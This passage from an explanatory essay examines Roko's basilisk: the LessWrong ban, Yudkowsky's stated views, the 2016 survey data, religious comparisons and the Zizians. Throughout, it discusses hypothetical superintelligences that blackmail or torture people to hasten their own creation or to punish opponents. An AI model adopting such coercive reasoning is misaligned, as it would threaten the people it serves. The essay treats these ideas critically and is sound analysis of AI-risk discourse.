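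Roko's scenario is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky and Soares's. Roko's AI appears when alignment has gone well and a benevolent machine is in charge, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to fail. If they are right, the machine Roko described will never exist. Both arguments assume that people can build a superintelligence, so a critic who refuted that assumption would defeat both. But that would be an argument about technology, and the likeness to hell would not strengthen it.

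A claim's religious form also does not make it false. May recalls that American evangelicals who expected the end of the world regularly predicted nuclear wars. Their theology was a poor reason to expect one, but the missiles existed, and people with no interest in scripture had good reasons to fear them. May advises policymakers to listen to AI-risk advocates as they would to a religious group, and not to treat their views as neutral expertise. This advice is sensible when an advocate relies on assumptions that outsiders do not share, but less so when outsiders can check the argument themselves.

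A likeness to religion can still justify some caution. People want to live forever and to matter, so they may be too ready to accept a theory that offers both. Epstein similarly traces the recurring patterns to human anxiety about death and the future. This is a reason to give less weight to the confidence of people inside the movement. The argument is weaker against Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer whom Davis mentioned to Metz. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger and has put his own estimate of the existential threat above 50%. Metz replied that many of Hinton's former students disagree with him, which is a reason for doubt unrelated to religion.

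The critics' best answer is that the episode reveals habits of thought, regardless of what doctrine LessWrong accepted. The software commentator Carl Brown, quoted in West Coast Stat Views, grants that some people worried about AI reject every version of the basilisk, but he says the story is still "indicative of the powers that rationalists ascribe" to a superintelligence. The reaction in 2010 gives him some support. The main objection on LessWrong was that the AI would have no motive to carry out its threat, not that it couldn't rebuild a dead person's mind from surviving records. People used to imagining minds without practical limits may credit an AI with too much power, and the same habit could make them overestimate how easily it would defeat humanity.

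But people often grant a premise in order to attack the next step of an argument, so the thread is weak evidence of what its users believed about the AI's powers. Killing people is also much easier than resurrecting them. Brown has identified something worth checking in the usual case for AI risk, and readers can check it by asking at each step what power the argument needs and whether a real machine could have it.

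### Cult accusations from other directions

Some effective altruists reply that the critics' habit of condemning hopes of progress as millenarian, or as a false heaven on earth, is itself theological. They trace it to Catholic and Anglican polemics against Calvinists, and to twentieth-century disputes over postmillennialism, the doctrine that Christ will return after a long age of improvement. Even if this history is right, Torres and Gebru could have inherited the vocabulary without the theology, and they object more to particular people's claims about AI than to progress itself. Religious origins would also be no more evidence against their argument than a resemblance to hell is against Yudkowsky's.

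People who want AI to advance faster also use the language of cults against those who fear it. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that in June 2023 Marc Andreessen described fear of AI as a "moral panic" and called the people who spread it "Baptists". His language became much harsher in April 2026, after a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. The same day, Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. He attached a photograph of Charles Manson, according to Religion News Service. Torres counts accelerationism as part of the same secular religion, and so would include Andreessen among the believers.

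The attack had no apparent connection with the basilisk. *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a *Washington Post* story carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, reported that federal officials said the suspect was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" from AI. Someone who feared Roko's AI would have had a reason to help Altman. Advocates of AI safety, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack, although one organiser told the *Post* that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. That risk exists whether or not the arguments are sound. Andreessen's opponents are also not the only people who warn of catastrophe, since Altman and other industry leaders have said that AI could cause mass destruction.

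## Was the basilisk a fringe idea that LessWrong rejected?

Defenders of the Rationalists usually answer the comparison with hell by saying that Roko spoke only for himself. Rob Bensinger gave the fullest version of this reply in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. Anyone with a few points of karma, a score based on other users' votes, could publish on LessWrong without endorsement. Other users promptly rejected Roko's main points, and little came of them. Bensinger complained that David Auerbach's *Slate* article called users "freaked out" without asking how many, if any, believed the argument. In his view, outsiders inferred from the ban that users believed it, and the ban then kept users from correcting them. He added that using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than owning a blog where somebody once posted one.

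Bensinger is right that most readers rejected the post, but his account makes Roko sound more marginal than he was. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko was a prolific and well-respected poster who was then an intern at SIAI, Yudkowsky's institute. People there were already discussing something like the basilisk by July 2010. Another researcher later wrote that the post was based on "garbled versions" of his own work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which he had discussed with Roko. The idea therefore came from the small circle of people who worked on these problems.

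### What Yudkowsky believed

Yudkowsky might have thought Roko's argument was sound, that some variant of it might be, or only that it could distress people. In his first reply in 2010, he gave both the distress and the risk that such a threat could work as reasons for the ban.

The same reply contains good evidence that Yudkowsky did not accept the argument as Roko stated it. He suggested that a friendly AI, meaning one that reliably preserves human values, should cancel out the effects of any real blackmail so that no superintelligence would gain by attempting it. Roko's blackmailer was itself a friendly AI, so Yudkowsky would hardly have relied on one for protection if he had agreed with Roko.

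This fits what Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014. He said it had been obvious to him that no AI pursuing CEV would torture people for having heard Roko's idea. He had discarded that part almost automatically and thought instead about the whole class of similar scenarios, which did strike him as potentially dangerous. In another comment, which RationalWiki quotes, he gave a probability of "~0" that a friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it exist. He said he would have built a different AI if he had expected a design to do that.

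But readers had reason to think he was frightened. He wrote in 2010 that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Four years later he was still holding back some of his objections to the basilisk, in case the published ones turned out to be flawed. Both statements support the second possibility, that he thought a variant might work.

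It is unclear how likely Yudkowsky thought it was that some version of the argument would work. In the comments under Bensinger's post, one defender said it would be very surprising if Yudkowsky gave even a 5% chance to a quick repair that made the argument work on humans. A critic put the chance he gave to some viable version at 10%. Both were guessing, and their main disagreement was over how much of the ban came from anger. Yudkowsky says he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet. The critic asked how anger could account for a ban that lasted for years. Anger could explain the capital letters and perhaps the deletion, but not the years of moderation that followed.

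Concern about distress is not enough to explain the ban either. One LessWrong user pointed out that the forum's arguments against religion could also throw a devout reader into a crisis, and nobody banned those. Yudkowsky's worry that some variant of the basilisk might work seems necessary to explain why he treated this subject differently.

### Why ban an argument you think is wrong?

Critics find it odd to ban an idea that nobody accepts. Yudkowsky's answer is that an information hazard needs to be only possibly dangerous if knowing about it does people no good. Let q be the chance that discussion leads someone to a version that works, H the harm this would do, and V the value of the discussion. Deleting the post then makes sense if

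q × H > V.

Yudkowsky saw "no upside" to being exposed to the basilisk, which sets V at zero. Any q above zero is then enough, so he could consistently say that the probability of the argument being true was irrelevant.

The claim that V was zero is the weak point. Roko had presented the post partly as a warning about a flaw in a proposed AI design, and a critic under Bensinger's post noted that LessWrong was then the main forum for discussing such designs. Telling SIAI privately would not have reached anyone else who might build an AI with the same flaw. A defender replied that Roko's moral point was that a utilitarian AI might commit atrocities for the greater good, and that he could have made it with an ordinary example that put no one at risk. He could have, but an ordinary example would have left out the possible problem with decision theory, which was new.

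In another exchange under the same post, one user compared the ban to software security. The user argued that a good engineer adds safeguards to critical code even after failing to find a bug, and that Yudkowsky was showing the same care. A critic answered that engineers find bugs by having many people inspect the code, whereas the ban kept people from inspecting the argument. The critic had the better case, because copies of the post survived elsewhere.

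Yudkowsky came to regret how he had handled Roko's post, though he described the mistake differently at different times. On LessWrong he wrote that "the attempt to censor was botched and I regret the botchery". He said he should have privately asked Roko to take the post down, without commenting in public, so he regretted the method but still wanted the post gone. In 2014 he said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and RationalWiki reports that he also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

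### Nightmares and breakdowns

*Slate* claimed, in a passage reproduced by West Coast Stat Views, that Yudkowsky said Roko's post had given several of the forum's users nightmares and driven them "to the point of breakdown".

The surviving statements from 2010 are more limited. Roko reported that one worried person at SIAI was having nightmares. Yudkowsky quoted that remark at the top of his angry reply, which may be why it was attributed to him. The person was already having nightmares when Roko wrote the post, so it cannot have started them. The *Observer* also printed a rumour that one reader had a nervous breakdown, but neither Roko's remark nor Yudkowsky's comments mention a breakdown.

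The evidence also points to more than one distressed reader. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky claimed that the idea had caused psychological damage to "at least some readers", though he gave no number or details. Separately, RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers kept emailing them for help with an idea they could not discuss on the forum. Some of these readers were fairly sure that the argument was silly but were frightened anyway. The article also links to posters who tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct them. The editors disliked LessWrong, but they had little reason to invent requests for help, and their article includes a long section meant to calm such readers.

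### How many people took it seriously?

During the ban, a few users said they thought the idea was dangerous. One wrote that he and others had "good reasons" to think so but could not explain them without spreading the idea. Another found the idea silly but still expected it to "stop being dangerous in the following decades", as people came to understand decision theory better. After the *Slate* article, a user guessed that fewer than ten people who knew of the basilisk believed it, and that more people avoided it just in case, because of Yudkowsky's reaction.

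Better figures come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which covered the forum's wider community six years after the post. Its organisers asked, "Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct?" Of the 1,469 people who answered, 75 (5.1%) said yes and 1,055 (71.8%) said no. The other 339 (23.1%) said the argument was correct but its conclusions did not apply for other reasons.

The 5.1% probably overestimates sincere belief. Eight of the 75 had said earlier in the survey that they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was, and a few people in any survey will agree to almost anything. The middle group is harder to dismiss. Together with the 75, it brings the share of respondents who saw some merit in the reasoning to 28%, which is a lot for an argument the community is said to have rejected.

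The organisers also asked, "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" Of 1,606 people, 142 (8.8%) said yes, and 189 (11.8%) said yes, "but only because I worry about everything". Most of the worry was brief. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 93 of 1,518 people chose a day or more, 25 chose a week or more, and four chose "years". Anxiety about the basilisk was more common among autistic respondents, which gives slight support to a friend of Auerbach's who had called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism". But the increase was much larger among people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

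These answers call for some caution. About four in five respondents said they had never felt any anxiety, but more than half of those who then answered the question about how long they had worried reported at least a few seconds. Some must have counted thinking about the basilisk as worrying about it. The respondents also chose to take part, and only 13% were regular readers of LessWrong by then. Anyone the episode drove away in 2010 would probably not have been there to answer.

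The survey also helps test the suspicion that Yudkowsky's institute profits from fear of the basilisk. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to the institute, but they gave only $6,601, roughly 5% of the total, which is about their share of the respondents. Their higher rate of giving doesn't show that they were paying to escape punishment, since people who worry about one danger from AI may well worry about others.

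### Did LessWrong accept the premises?

RationalWiki makes a more careful accusation than *Slate* did. According to its article, neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky holds that the basilisk is true, but they "advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". The blogger behind *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* similarly counts at least four premises that are nearly unique to the community. Yudkowsky's own positions were as follows:

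| Step in the argument | Yudkowsky's position |
|---|---|
| People will build a superintelligence of enormous power | Accepted |
| A well-designed one would pursue CEV | His own proposal; he later called it obsolete, but people still discussed it as the plan in 2010 |
| Harms to different people can be added up and compared | Accepted |
| An accurate copy of you is you | Accepted |
| Agents can cooperate without any causal contact | Accepted, if they know enough about each other |
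| One agent can blackmail another in the same way | Feared that some version might work, but said that rational agents ignore blackmail and that no human knows enough to be a victim |
| A benevolent AI would torture people to bring forward its own creation | Rejected |

He also accepted the many-worlds interpretation, though only Roko's lottery plan depends on it. "Almost all" is therefore fair. But the argument depends on every step, and the last two steps turn an odd set of beliefs into a threat.

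A critic commenting on Bensinger's post argued that Yudkowsky ought to have believed Roko's argument. The critic called it "fundamentally correct" if a future AI can torture people, adds up harms as a utilitarian would, and follows a theory like TDT. A defender responded by citing the policy of refusing all blackmail. The critic replied that humans cannot reliably commit themselves to anything, and that an AI could commit itself to ignoring their refusal. The defender conceded that some theories like TDT probably do allow blackmail, and that nobody had formally shown which ones. Yudkowsky was thus relying on a result he expected from a finished theory.

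That is a weakness in his position, but it doesn't show that he secretly accepted the conclusion. When an argument leads to an absurd conclusion, a person can reasonably decide that one of the premises must be wrong before knowing which. Another commenter said that a valid basilisk would make him reconsider his decision theory, and complained that LessWrong's users accept too many strange conclusions when "sometimes bullets should be dodged". Most of them did reject the basilisk. The shared premises better explain why the idea arose on LessWrong and frightened some of its readers, when most outsiders found it merely funny.

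According to RationalWiki, Michael Anissimov wrote in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". He had been advocacy director at Yudkowsky's institute but had left by then.

### The Zizians

The most troubling evidence that some people took the basilisk seriously concerns the Zizians, a small group that broke with the Rationalists. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, after whom the group is named, had been preoccupied with the idea. LaSota wrote on her blog that she came to believe all unfriendly AIs would unite to have her "tortured until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

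LaSota's fear was almost the reverse of Roko's, since she imagined hostile AIs punishing someone for trying to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky said he was worried about this kind of variant. Her words show that such an idea could still frighten someone after LessWrong's users had answered Roko, though they do not show that the threat was real.

Members of the group face unproven charges over several deaths. The blog passage is not evidence that anyone committed a killing or that fear of AI was the motive. Someone who believed what LaSota described would have had a selfish reason to stop trying to save the world, but that does not by itself explain violence.

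One splinter group is weak evidence of how common the belief was. The 2016 survey suggests that lasting fear was rare, and the Zizians had left the Rationalist community. But a fringe belief can do serious harm to the few people who hold it, and LaSota's version used ideas about AI and acausal threats that had circulated there for years.

Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a central organisation in the Rationalist community, made a broader concession about the group's beliefs. She said the "all-or-nothing" idea that AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Many people who have never worried about the basilisk hold some version of that idea. Salamon was describing how such high stakes can affect a group, which is a danger even if the people who warn about AI are right.
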